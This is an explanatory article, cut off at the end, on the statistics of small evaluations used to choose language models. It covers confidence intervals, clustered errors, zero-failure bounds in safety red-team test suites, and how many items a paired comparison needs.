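# Choosing a language model from a small evaluation: what a handful of examples can and cannot show

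## What is a small pilot evaluation, and what is it asked to show?

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read text and write text in reply. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) write in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that researchers can choose from thousands of them. Benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores, help narrow the choice, but they seldom match the task at hand, so people try a few models on their own examples. A pilot evaluation is a small preliminary test of this kind, using anywhere from a few examples to a few dozen, done before choosing a model or starting a larger study.

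In an invented example, a purchasing department wants a model to find the notice period in its supplier contracts. An employee picks five contracts, gives each one to three models and checks the answers by hand. Model A gets all five right, model B four and model C three, so the department adopts A.

### The statistics of five contracts

An item is one test example, consisting of an input, the model's answer and the answer's score. Here the input is a contract, the answer is a notice period, and the score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A averages 100% over the test, B 80% and C 60%.

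The department wants to know how well a model would handle the thousands of contracts it has yet to process, not the five that somebody has just read. The population is all the contracts the test is meant to represent, and the five are a sample from it. A model's true accuracy is the share of the population it would get right. Nobody observes that number, so the test score serves as an estimate of it.

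The standard error is the typical distance between a score measured on a sample and the true value. For items marked right or wrong, it equals √(θ(1−θ)/N), where θ is the true accuracy and N is the number of items. If A's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error on five contracts is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 18 percentage points. Because N is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. A model that fails on a fifth of all contracts will still get five out of five right by chance about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and one that fails on three in ten will do so about one time in six.

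A 95% confidence interval expresses this roughness as a range, computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the observed score in place of the unknown θ to calculate the standard error. Model A's observed score is 1, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and a range of exactly 100% to 100%, even though A was tested on only five contracts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this failure in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the formula is based) and recommend other methods for small tests. One of these, the Wilson interval, gives 57% to 100% for A and 38% to 96% for B.

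Those two ranges overlap heavily, but because both models read the same contracts, a paired comparison, which compares their answers on each contract, is a better way to judge A against B. Both models were right on four contracts, so those four don't help show which is better. On the remaining contract, A was right and B was wrong. That contract is the only evidence that A is better, and if the two models were equally good, B would have been just as likely to be the one that got it right.

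Pairing is still worth doing, as a longer test shows. Suppose the department had marked 100 contracts, with 90 right for A and 80 for B. Treated as two separate samples, the scores give a difference of 10 points with a standard error of 5. Now suppose that only A got 12 of the contracts right and only B got 2 right. The disagreement rate, which is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right, is then 14%, and the standard error of the same 10-point difference falls to about 3.6 points. It falls because contracts that are easy for both models, or hard for both, no longer add noise to the comparison.

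### Good enough, better, or best

The department could take its result to mean that A is good enough for the work, that A is better than B, or that A is the best model available. Each claim needs different evidence, but people confuse them.

Whether A is good enough depends on the department's standard, not on how B or C performs. Suppose the department can accept one wrong notice period in twenty. A model that just meets this standard would get five out of five 77% of the time, compared with 33% for the model that fails on a fifth of contracts. A perfect score is therefore only weak evidence that A is good enough. A could also be better than B without either meeting the standard, because that comparison depends only on the difference between them.

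The claim that A is the best available model covers every model the department could have bought, including those it never tried. Picking the top scorer adds another difficulty, because the highest of several noisy scores probably owes something to luck. In practice, circumstances often limit which models count as available. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* (Delourme, Redjdal and colleagues, 2025) considered only models that could run on the team's own machines, because the hospital records it used could not leave the building. *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive* (2025), which describes tools for exploring brain recordings, left OpenAI's most advanced models untested because of their cost, and called its selection "a pragmatic snapshot of what was available and affordable at the time". That is a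 reasonable way to choose, but it supports a much smaller claim than that a model is the best available.

### How far the result has to travel

Each of these claims also generalizes beyond the five contracts, at minimum to new contracts of the same kind. Standard errors and confidence intervals measure uncertainty only for this narrowest generalization, and they do so properly only if the sample resembles the population. Five contracts drawn at random from the archive would be a suitable sample, but five taken from the top of the pile might not be if they all came from one supplier, and no formula would reveal the problem.

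Generalizing to other runs, prompts and graders is a longer step. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same contract can get a different answer on another run. Rewording the instruction can also change the answer. Grading can vary too. If the answer sheet has "three months", one person might accept "three months, to the end of a quarter", while a colleague or an LLM judge (a language model used to grade other models' answers) might not.

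The broadest claim a pilot is asked to support is that its result will hold for other tasks, other users and later models. A department that has tested models on notice periods has learned little about how well they summarize legal disputes, and A's maker may replace the model next spring. The department would need to test the other tasks, or argue that they resemble the one it tried, because adding more contracts to the same test would not help.

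In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) rewrote standard programming problems to suit different kinds of user and had LLM judges compare two models' answers from each user's point of view. When the judges compared GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner, the win rate was 3% on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. A neutral rewording left it at 6%, so the reversal came from fitting the problems to the user. The users were simulated and the judges were models, so this is stronger evidence of how readily a preference can flip than of what real beginners prefer.

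### Why the tests are small

The most obvious reason evaluations are kept small is that an expert usually has to establish the correct answers before anyone can mark a model right or wrong, which takes time and money. For *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal practice, lawyers and doctoral students needed an average of three hours per item, at an estimated labour cost of more than 100 yuan a question. At that rate, a hundred items take 300 hours. For the test in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three specialists each studied 289 records of AI systems at work and judged what had gone wrong. This took them about 346 hours in all, and the researchers write that they put quality ahead of scale.

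The jobs that people most want to test are also narrow ones. Bowyer and colleagues observe that the large public benchmarks, with thousands of items, tend to cover fairly simple tasks that many models have already mastered, while tests of advanced or specialised work run from tens to hundreds of items per task. Their examples include some of the best-known names in the field:

| Benchmark | What one item is | Items | Date |
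|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | a competition mathematics problem | 15 | yearly exam |
| LangChain tool use | a question that requires calling software tools | 20 | in use by 2025 |
| LiveBench | a question from a regularly refreshed set | about 55 per task | 2025 |
| MLE-bench | a machine-learning competition | 75 | 2025 |
| FrontierMath | an expert-written mathematics problem | about 300 | 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | a real software issue to resolve | 500 | 2024 |
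| CUAD | a contract labelled by law students and checked by attorneys | 510 | 2021 |

CUAD cost an estimated $2 million, or close to $4,000 per contract. Even for larger tests, the total number of examples can mislead, because readers often want the score on one part of the test. FrontierMath divides its 300 problems among 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems.

Tests that people make for themselves are even smaller, and often informal. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. Twelve start with a "vibe check", in which they try the system by hand and form an impression. Some use public leaderboards to shortlist models, but none runs the big benchmark suites on a product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Itzhak and colleagues surveyed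 51 volunteers recruited through social media and found that 82% had vibe-tested models, and 86% had used a model that felt different from what its benchmark scores suggested. People who volunteer for a survey about testing models probably test more than most. But researchers vibe-test too, and Itzhak and colleagues say they chose the models for their own annotation work this way.

One of van der Maden's interviewees held that "the right evaluation strategy has to be proportional to what is at stake", and for a tool that drafts internal memos, an afternoon with ten examples may well be proportionate. Problems start when a test is too small for the question it is used to answer. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) describes a typical situation in which a developer must find the best of 40 combinations of 8 models and 5 prompts, using 30 items, and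 then justify the choice in a written report. The statistical software that accompanies the paper does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. Authors don't routinely report uncertainty for larger tests either. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% gave any statistics.

### Published choices from a few items

Researchers who use a language model as a tool often describe in a paragraph or two how they picked it. The smallest test discussed here comes from software engineering. In *CIAO*, De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026) built a program that writes architecture documentation, an overview of how a software system fits together. To choose its model, they had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Large 2 each document three code repositories, then discussed the results in focus groups. GPT-5 produced the most accurate documents with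 the least invented content, so they made it the default, but users can switch to another model. The researchers call this "an exploratory pilot study" and warn that their findings may not carry over to other model configurations.

They then ran a larger study, in which 22 developers each reviewed documentation that GPT-5 had written for a repository they had worked on. Fifteen agreed that it gave valuable insight into the system. This is evidence about whether GPT-5 is good enough, but it adds nothing to the comparison with Claude and Gemini, which is still based on three repositories.

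In their hospital study, Delourme and colleagues tested their choice much more thoroughly. They wanted to automate OncoDoc2, a decision tree for breast cancer treatment. A clinician answers its questions about a patient, and the path of answers leads to a recommendation. The researchers tried five models on 20 patient summaries, with 220 questions in all, and ran every prompt twice. OpenChat answered about 70% correctly and Mistral about 64%. These two also had the lowest carbon emissions, the other criterion, and the researchers took both forward. Because each patient accounts for about eleven questions, one confusing summary can cause several wrong answers, so the test provides less information than 220 unrelated questions would.

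After refining the prompts on 200 summaries (including the original 20), the researchers tested the combined system on 30 held-out summaries, which they used only to score the chosen system. It answered 75.57% of the questions correctly, but its treatment recommendation matched the clinicians' for only five of the 30 patients (16.67%). The gap arises because a single wrong answer sends the patient down the wrong branch of the tree. If errors were independent, a system with that accuracy would answer six questions in a row correctly less than one time in five. The researchers concluded that the approach gave poor results as a decision support system. The pilot could not have shown that even the best model they tried was not good enough, because it scored individual answers and did not test whether the system could follow a whole path through the tree correctly.

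Other studies drew narrower conclusions from their pilots. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers use human raters to judge machine-written text, used a model to extract details from a large body of papers. To choose the model, the team compared three on 26 papers that people had already annotated. The model listed as GPT-4o-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the team used it for the rest of the same corpus. The pilot result therefore had to generalize only to new papers of the same kind.

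In psychotherapy research, *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale* (Yim, Muran and colleagues, 2026) compared how four ChatGPT models scored the depth of clients' engagement with their own feelings in 79 transcripts. The researchers chose o3-mini, partly for its efficiency, although the models' confidence intervals overlapped. All the transcripts came from the scale's published manual, which the models may have been trained on, so the researchers call the work a proof of concept and ask for tests on transcripts from elsewhere.

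Even with about a hundred questions, the top models can also score almost the same. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Effect of large language model assistance on undergraduate art history question-answering performance*, gave three models 104 multiple-choice questions, three times each, to select one for a trial with students. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 96.2%, Qwen2.5-Plus 95.2% and ChatGPT-4o 92.6%, so the top two were one question apart. They chose DeepSeek-V3 and described the comparison as "a pragmatic selection step", not an exhaustive ranking. They also report each model's accuracy on the two halves of the question set, to check that the halves were equally hard. Those figures combine to about 91% for DeepSeek-V3, 88% for Qwen2.5-Plus and 83% for ChatGPT-4o. The order is the same, but the scores are five to ten points lower on the same 104 questions, a larger difference than the one point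 that had separated the top two models.

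## How much do five, thirty or a hundred examples reveal about one model?

Model A answered all five questions correctly, so the textbook 95% interval for its accuracy has zero width, which can't be right. Other methods give a sensible range even for a test this small.

### Three ranges for five out of five

The textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, takes its standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, takes it from the true accuracy instead. It contains every true accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors. For a perfect score the condition is 1 − θ ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1−θ)/5). Squaring both sides and cancelling a factor of 1 − θ leaves θ ≥ 5/(5 + 1.96²), which is 0.566. The interval therefore runs from 57% to 100%. For an observed score p on N items, with z = 1.96, the general formula is:

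Wilson interval = [p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1−p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the middle of this interval as a weighted average of the observed score and 50%, as if somebody had added about four imaginary items, half of them right and half wrong. The imaginary items carry a lot of weight when there are only five real ones and almost none when there are a thousand. A simplified version, the Agresti–Coull interval, adds two right and two wrong answers to the data, then applies the textbook formula.

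The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible score. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a model would get the observed score or higher 2.5% of the time. For five out of five, that accuracy, θ, satisfies θ⁵ = 0.025, so θ is 0.478 and the interval runs from 48% to 100%. When the score isn't perfect, the upper end is the true accuracy at which a model would get the observed score or lower 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true accuracy is, but the guarantee usually makes the interval wider than necessary.

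A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true accuracy was before the test. Under a uniform prior, every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After S right answers out of N, the updated beliefs follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is its central 95%. For five out of five, the probability that the true accuracy lies below θ is θ⁶, and the interval runs from 54% to 99.6%.

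The department can accept one wrong notice period in twenty, and the same curve gives a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, that A is at least that good. That figure depends on the prior. Neither the Wilson nor the exact interval gives such a probability, because their 95% describes how often the method's intervals would contain the true accuracy over many repeated tests.

For a practical decision it hardly matters whether the lower end is 48%, 54% or 57%. More items make a far bigger difference, as these intervals for a model that gets 80% of its test right show:

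| Items | Right | Textbook | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99% | 36% to 96% |
| 30 | 24 | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% | 61% to 92% | 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% | 77.4% to 82.4% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

At 100 items the methods agree to within about a point, but the interval is still about 16 points wide. A tester who wants a narrower interval can calculate how many items it requires. Anglin calculates that for a model with a true accuracy of 80%, a 95% interval that extends no more than 10 points either side requires 61 items, while 5 points requires 245 and 2.5 points requires 983. At a true accuracy of 90%, the numbers fall to 40, 145 and 562.

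Only examples relevant to the question count towards these totals. Suppose the department wants to know how often a model finds a notice period when a contract contains one. If a quarter of its contracts contain one, the department would have to label about 580 contracts to get 145 relevant ones.

### Why the textbook interval fails on small tests

The textbook confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few examples, the bell curve fits poorly, especially for scores near 0% or 100%, and the standard error estimated from the observed score is also unreliable.

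A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets a perfect score on five items 59% of the time, and the textbook 95% interval then has zero width and misses the true value. The interval includes 90% only when the model scores three or four, which happens 40% of the time. The 95% Wilson interval includes the true value 92% of the time. With 30 items and a true accuracy of 95%, the textbook interval still includes the true value only about 78% of the time, mostly because perfect scores are so common.

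The textbook interval doesn't become steadily more reliable as items are added. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed exactly how often it contains the true rate for many combinations of test size and true rate. For a true rate of 50%, it does so 95.1% of the time with 17 items and 90.4% with 18. For 20% (or, by symmetry, 80%), it does better with 30 items than with 98. These jumps occur because a test of 18 items has only 19 possible scores, and only some of those scores give intervals that contain the true rate. A small change in the test can remove a score from that group, and the interval's coverage then falls by the whole probability of that score.

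According to many statistics textbooks, the formula is acceptable when the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 items and a true accuracy of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, yet the coverage is 91.9%. For 40 items or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, which gives somewhat more weight than the uniform prior to accuracies near 0 and 100%.

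Bowyer and colleagues simulated language model evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 100% and, for each one, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even at 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. To bootstrap a score, an analyst draws new samples of the same size from the observed answers, with repeats allowed, and records how much the score varies among them. The method is popular because it needs no formula. But if all five observed answers are right, every new sample scores 100% and the interval shrinks to zero width, just as the textbook one does.

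For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, since both came close to their stated coverage at every size. They prefer Bayesian methods for more complicated cases, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to F1 because F1 is not a simple average. Anglin suggests adding one imaginary item of each outcome (correct find, false alarm, miss and correct rejection) before bootstrapping F1. In her simulations, this brought coverage to about 95%, while the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% on tests of 30 to 100 items in which one item in ten was relevant.

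One objection is that the central limit theorem works well enough when its assumptions hold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its whole framework on the theorem, for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that, but reply that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large tests, so nobody has to decide how many questions are enough for the theorem to work. Their reply is hard to dispute for a single right-or-wrong score, since a standard Python library computes the Wilson interval in one line.

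Priors are more contentious, because a Bayesian interval depends on one and critics object that the choice can be arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that test results, not the testers' expectations, determine the range. They concede that a well-informed prior could give narrower intervals, but testers seldom have reliable enough knowledge to set one. The researchers also simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. Coverage generally stayed at least as good as the textbook interval's, though that is a weak standard. With only five items, even the choice between two supposedly neutral priors changes the interval. For a model that gets all five right, the lower end is 62% with the Jeffreys prior and 54% with the uniform prior.

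### How many items are enough to report an interval?

Arawjo tested single-model intervals under harsher conditions. His artificial data used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them at 10% or below or at 90% or above. He also drew small samples from the results of real models on large benchmarks and treated each full benchmark score as the truth. The table gives how often each 95% interval contained the true value:

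| Data | Items | Textbook | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| Artificial | 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Artificial | 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |
| Real benchmarks | 15 | 85% | 86% | 96% |
| Real benchmarks | 30 | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Real benchmarks | 100 | 95% | 95% | 96% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals on fewer than 100 items. When one model's answers are scored right or wrong, bootstrap intervals from 15 or 30 items contain the true score less often than they should, on both real and artificial data. By 100 items the problem seems to have mostly disappeared on the real data, but on the artificial data it seems to persist when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The problem is smaller for graded scores, such as a mark between 0 and 1. On 15 artificial items with graded scores, the ordinary bootstrap interval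 contained the true score 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the method Arawjo recommends, a t-interval computed on a transformed scale that keeps it between 0 and 1.

Arawjo's software refuses to report statistics below 15 items, but that cutoff is a judgement call. He describes it as only loosely informed by the simulations, in which 15 was the size where it was hardest to limit false alarms without losing the ability to detect real differences. He also had in mind that correcting for the errors of LLM judges requires a minimum number of human labels. The Wilson formula itself still works below 15 items. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommends it for as few as three runs. Three successes out of three give a range of 44% to 100%, which is a sound description of the uncertainty but rules out very little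 except a bad model.

### Thirty questions about three documents

Every interval so far assumes independent items. Suppose that the department asks ten questions about each of three contracts. The model answers all ten correctly for each of the first two contracts, but only four for the third, which is poorly scanned. It has 24 right out of 30, and the Wilson interval is 63% to 90%. But the score depends heavily on how many bad scans happened to be in a sample of three contracts.

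Miller adapts a tool from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, to this problem. A cluster is a group of items that entered the test together, such as the questions about one contract. The formula adds a term to the ordinary standard error:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here s̄ is the average score, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items, and the sum covers all pairs within the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. When items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If the items in a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as a single item.

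In the three-contract example, the ordinary standard error is 7.3 percentage points and the clustered standard error is about 16.3. The thirty questions therefore give an estimate about as precise as six independent questions would.

Even six is optimistic, because the analyst has only three contracts from which to estimate the variation between contracts. Anglin also recommends replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution, which depends on the number of clusters and is 4.3 for three clusters. This reduces the effective number of items to little more than one and widens the Wilson interval to roughly 16% to 99%. In her simulations, with 20 people each contributing about 30 texts, an Agresti–Coull interval adjusted only for the effective number of items covered the true value 93.0% of the time, and the extra correction raised this to 94.7%.

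Large benchmarks have the same problem. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three of them. The last column here divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio, to give the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
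| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP, but it measured these models' accuracy about as precisely as a test nearly three times the size. It spreads its questions over more passages, with about three per passage compared with about sixteen in DROP.

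Before building a test, a designer can estimate the loss from clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Ten questions per document with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.9, so 30 questions provide about as much information as 16 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much as five or six. The correlation is rarely known in advance, which is a good reason to prefer 30 documents with one question each when documents are easy to get and labels are hard to get.

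When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests with little data, the textbook interval contained the true value too rarely, even with clustered standard errors. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should across the different test sizes.

Repeated runs form clusters too. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how language models reason in games, and many of its trials shared the same game, prompt and history. The researchers computed Wilson intervals as if the trials were independent, then bootstrap intervals that resampled whole groups of trials. The bootstrap intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for individual models and 7.6 times as wide for all the models pooled. *Not the Same Protector* (2026),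 a study of when chatbots intervene to protect a user, used a single scenario with 30 runs in each condition. A behaviour that appeared in all 30 runs has a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%. The researchers warn that this range describes repetitions of that one scenario and supports no inference to others, so the 30 runs count as one item for a claim about scenarios in general.

### When a test finds no failures

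A rare but serious mistake, such as an invented notice period, can matter more than a model's average score. If the true failure rate is f, a test of n independent items shows no failures with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate still plausible after a test with no failures. This approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule for samples above 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

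A model that passes all five items in a test could still plausibly fail on up to 45% of similar items, the upper limit at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 9.5% after thirty items without a failure, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand. To rule out a failure rate of 1% at the same confidence, a tester needs 299 items without a failure. A model that fails on 1% of items will get through a test of 30 without a mistake 74% of the time.

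Priors matter much more when a model has no failures than they do for ordinary scores. After 30 items with no failures, the uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of about 3.1% and the Jeffreys prior about 1.6%. Over 10,000 contracts, the choice of prior alone changes the expected number of failures from roughly 310 to 160. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from such conflicts that analysts should put what they know into the prior, and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when somebody later uses them in a decision. Bowyer and colleagues instead prefer a neutral prior. The disagreement makes little practical difference for a score of 24 out of 30, but after zero failures the prior accounts for much of the estimate, and a tester with records of similar systems has good reason to use them.

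AI companies face this problem in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what eight widely used test suites could show under different assumed harm rates. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, which is useful evidence against a rate of 1%. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would also produce no harmful output 59% of the time.

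Comparing two harm rates takes far more prompts than putting a limit on one. Kaur considered a new model that halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and asked how many prompts would give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The answer is 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 if the test must also be able to detect a change for the worse. The standard sample-size formula gives the same figures:

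n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995] / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 3,679

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power. Using 1.96 in place of 1.645 gives the larger figure. The number is high because failures are rare. On 520 prompts, the old model would average about five harmful outputs and the new one between two and three, a difference that chance can easily produce or hide. AdvBench has 23% power for this comparison, and even the largest of the eight suites, with 2,100 prompts, has 59%.

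Kaur finds that such tests can still provide some evidence. No failures in 520 prompts raises the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by a factor of about 14, but raises the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3. The calculations assume particular harm rates and independent prompts, and Kaur notes that real suites often build their prompts from a limited number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, a suite provides less information than a third as many independent prompts would.

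What counts as one item also matters. Kaur cites the published safety documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a problem on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for that result is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the document doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one. Sampling one response per prompt would have let readers estimate that rate, but it could have missed prompts that cause harm only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

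## How often does a small test pick the better of two models?

The purchasing department only needed to choose between A and B, and a test too small to measure either model's accuracy well can still pick the better one. How often it does depends on the gap in accuracy between the models and on how often their answers differ.

Suppose that A's true accuracy is 80%, B's is 70%, and their disagreement rate is 20%. Then only A is right on 15% of contracts, only B is right on 5%, and the two models get the same score on the other 80%. The department couldn't know these figures in advance, but we can use them to calculate how often tests of different sizes would pick A.

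### From five items to a hundred

Call a contract that only A gets right a win for A, and one that only B gets right a win for B. The probability that five contracts produce w wins for A and l wins for B is:

P(w, l) = 5! / [w! l! (5 − w − l)!] × 0.15^w × 0.05^l × 0.80^(5 − w − l)

The models tie if neither wins a contract (0.80⁵ = 0.328), if each wins one (20 × 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.80³ = 0.077) or if each wins two (0.001). These add up to 41%. B wins more contracts than A in 12% of tests, usually by winning one when A wins none. A, the better model, leads in the remaining 47% of five-item tests.

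If the models' answers were independent, only A would be right on 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of contracts and only B on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. The disagreement rate would then be 38%. The same calculation also covers a department that gives each model its own separate set of contracts. The table compares the two situations, with rounded figures:

| Items | 20% disagreement: A leads | Tie | B leads | Independent answers: A leads | Tie | B leads |
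|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 41% | 12% | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| 30 | 86% | 8% | 7% | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| 50 | 93% | 3% | 3% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 94% | 2% | 4% |

On five items, A comes out ahead slightly more often when the models' answers are independent than when the models mostly succeed and fail on the same contracts, but B comes out ahead almost twice as often. Shared successes and failures turn many of those wrong results into ties. A tie is much better than a wrong result, because the department knows it has learned nothing and can mark more contracts or buy the cheaper model. If it tosses a coin after every tie, it picks A 67% of the time after five items, 89% after 30, 95% after 50 and 99% after 100.

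The department can use the same numbers to work out how much to trust a lead. Suppose it thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better model by 10 points, with 20% disagreement in either case. Each win for A is three times as probable if A is better (15% against 5%), and each win for B is three times as probable if B is better. A lead of k items therefore multiplies the odds that the leading model is better by 3ᵏ. In the department's test, A led by one contract, so the odds are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that A is better. A lead of two would make them 9 to 1. But if the department had already put the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of B, based on published benchmarks, A's one-contract lead would only bring them back to even.

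### Why five items can't prove a difference

A 75% probability is a reason to choose A, but few people would call it proof. The usual standard of proof is a significance test, which calculates how often two equally good models would produce a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

For paired pass/fail scores, the simplest such test is the exact sign test. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss and ignores the other items. The most lopsided result five items can produce is five wins to none. A fair coin gives five heads with probability 1/32, and a two-sided test also counts five tails, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. No result on five items can therefore be significant by this test. Six wins to none gives 0.031, so significance requires at least six disagreements. The department's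 comparison had one disagreement, which gives a p-value of 1.

For pass/fail comparisons, Arawjo recommends a less strict test, the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives a p-value of 0.031 for five wins to none. In his simulations of evaluations with 20 or more items, the mid-p test gave false alarms 1.9% of the time on artificial data, well below the permitted 5%, and detected more real differences than the exact test (33% against 28%). It hardly helps a tester with five items, because two models that disagree on 20% of items would disagree on all five in only about one in 3,000 evaluations.

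With 30 items, A leads in 86% of tests, but its lead is significant by the exact sign test in only about 10% of them. Even if B never beat A on a contract, which would make the gap 20 points, A's lead would be significant in only 57% of tests, because the rest would have fewer than the six disagreements needed for significance. With 100 items and the original 10-point gap, A leads in 99% of tests, and its lead is significant in 54%.

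The few significant results on 30 items also overstate the gap between the models. A must be at least six wins ahead for the result to be significant, so every significant result in its favour shows a difference of 20 points or more, at least twice the true one. A department that reported only significant results would therefore exaggerate A's advantage.

### How many items a proof takes

To calculate the size of test that would usually reach significance, give each item a difference score of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average difference score over the population is the true gap, δ. Squaring turns every disagreement into 1 and leaves every agreement at 0, so the average square is the disagreement rate, r. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives:

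Variance of one difference score = r − δ²

Standard error of the measured gap = √[(r − δ²) / n]

In the example, the variance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. Miller gives a formula for this variance that works for any kind of score, Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), where the covariance measures how much the two models succeed and fail on the same items. In the example, this gives 0.16 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.19. If the models are tested on separate samples, the covariance term disappears and the variance rises to 0.37, so each model needs almost twice as many items for the same precision.

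The sample-size formula follows from two requirements. To limit false alarms to 5%, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero before it counts as significant. For 80% power, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r − δ²) / δ²

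Miller's version splits the variance into separate parts so that it can also cover repeated runs of each model. For one run of pass/fail items, the formula gives these approximate numbers:

| True gap | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 38% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 290 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,190 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 3,310 |

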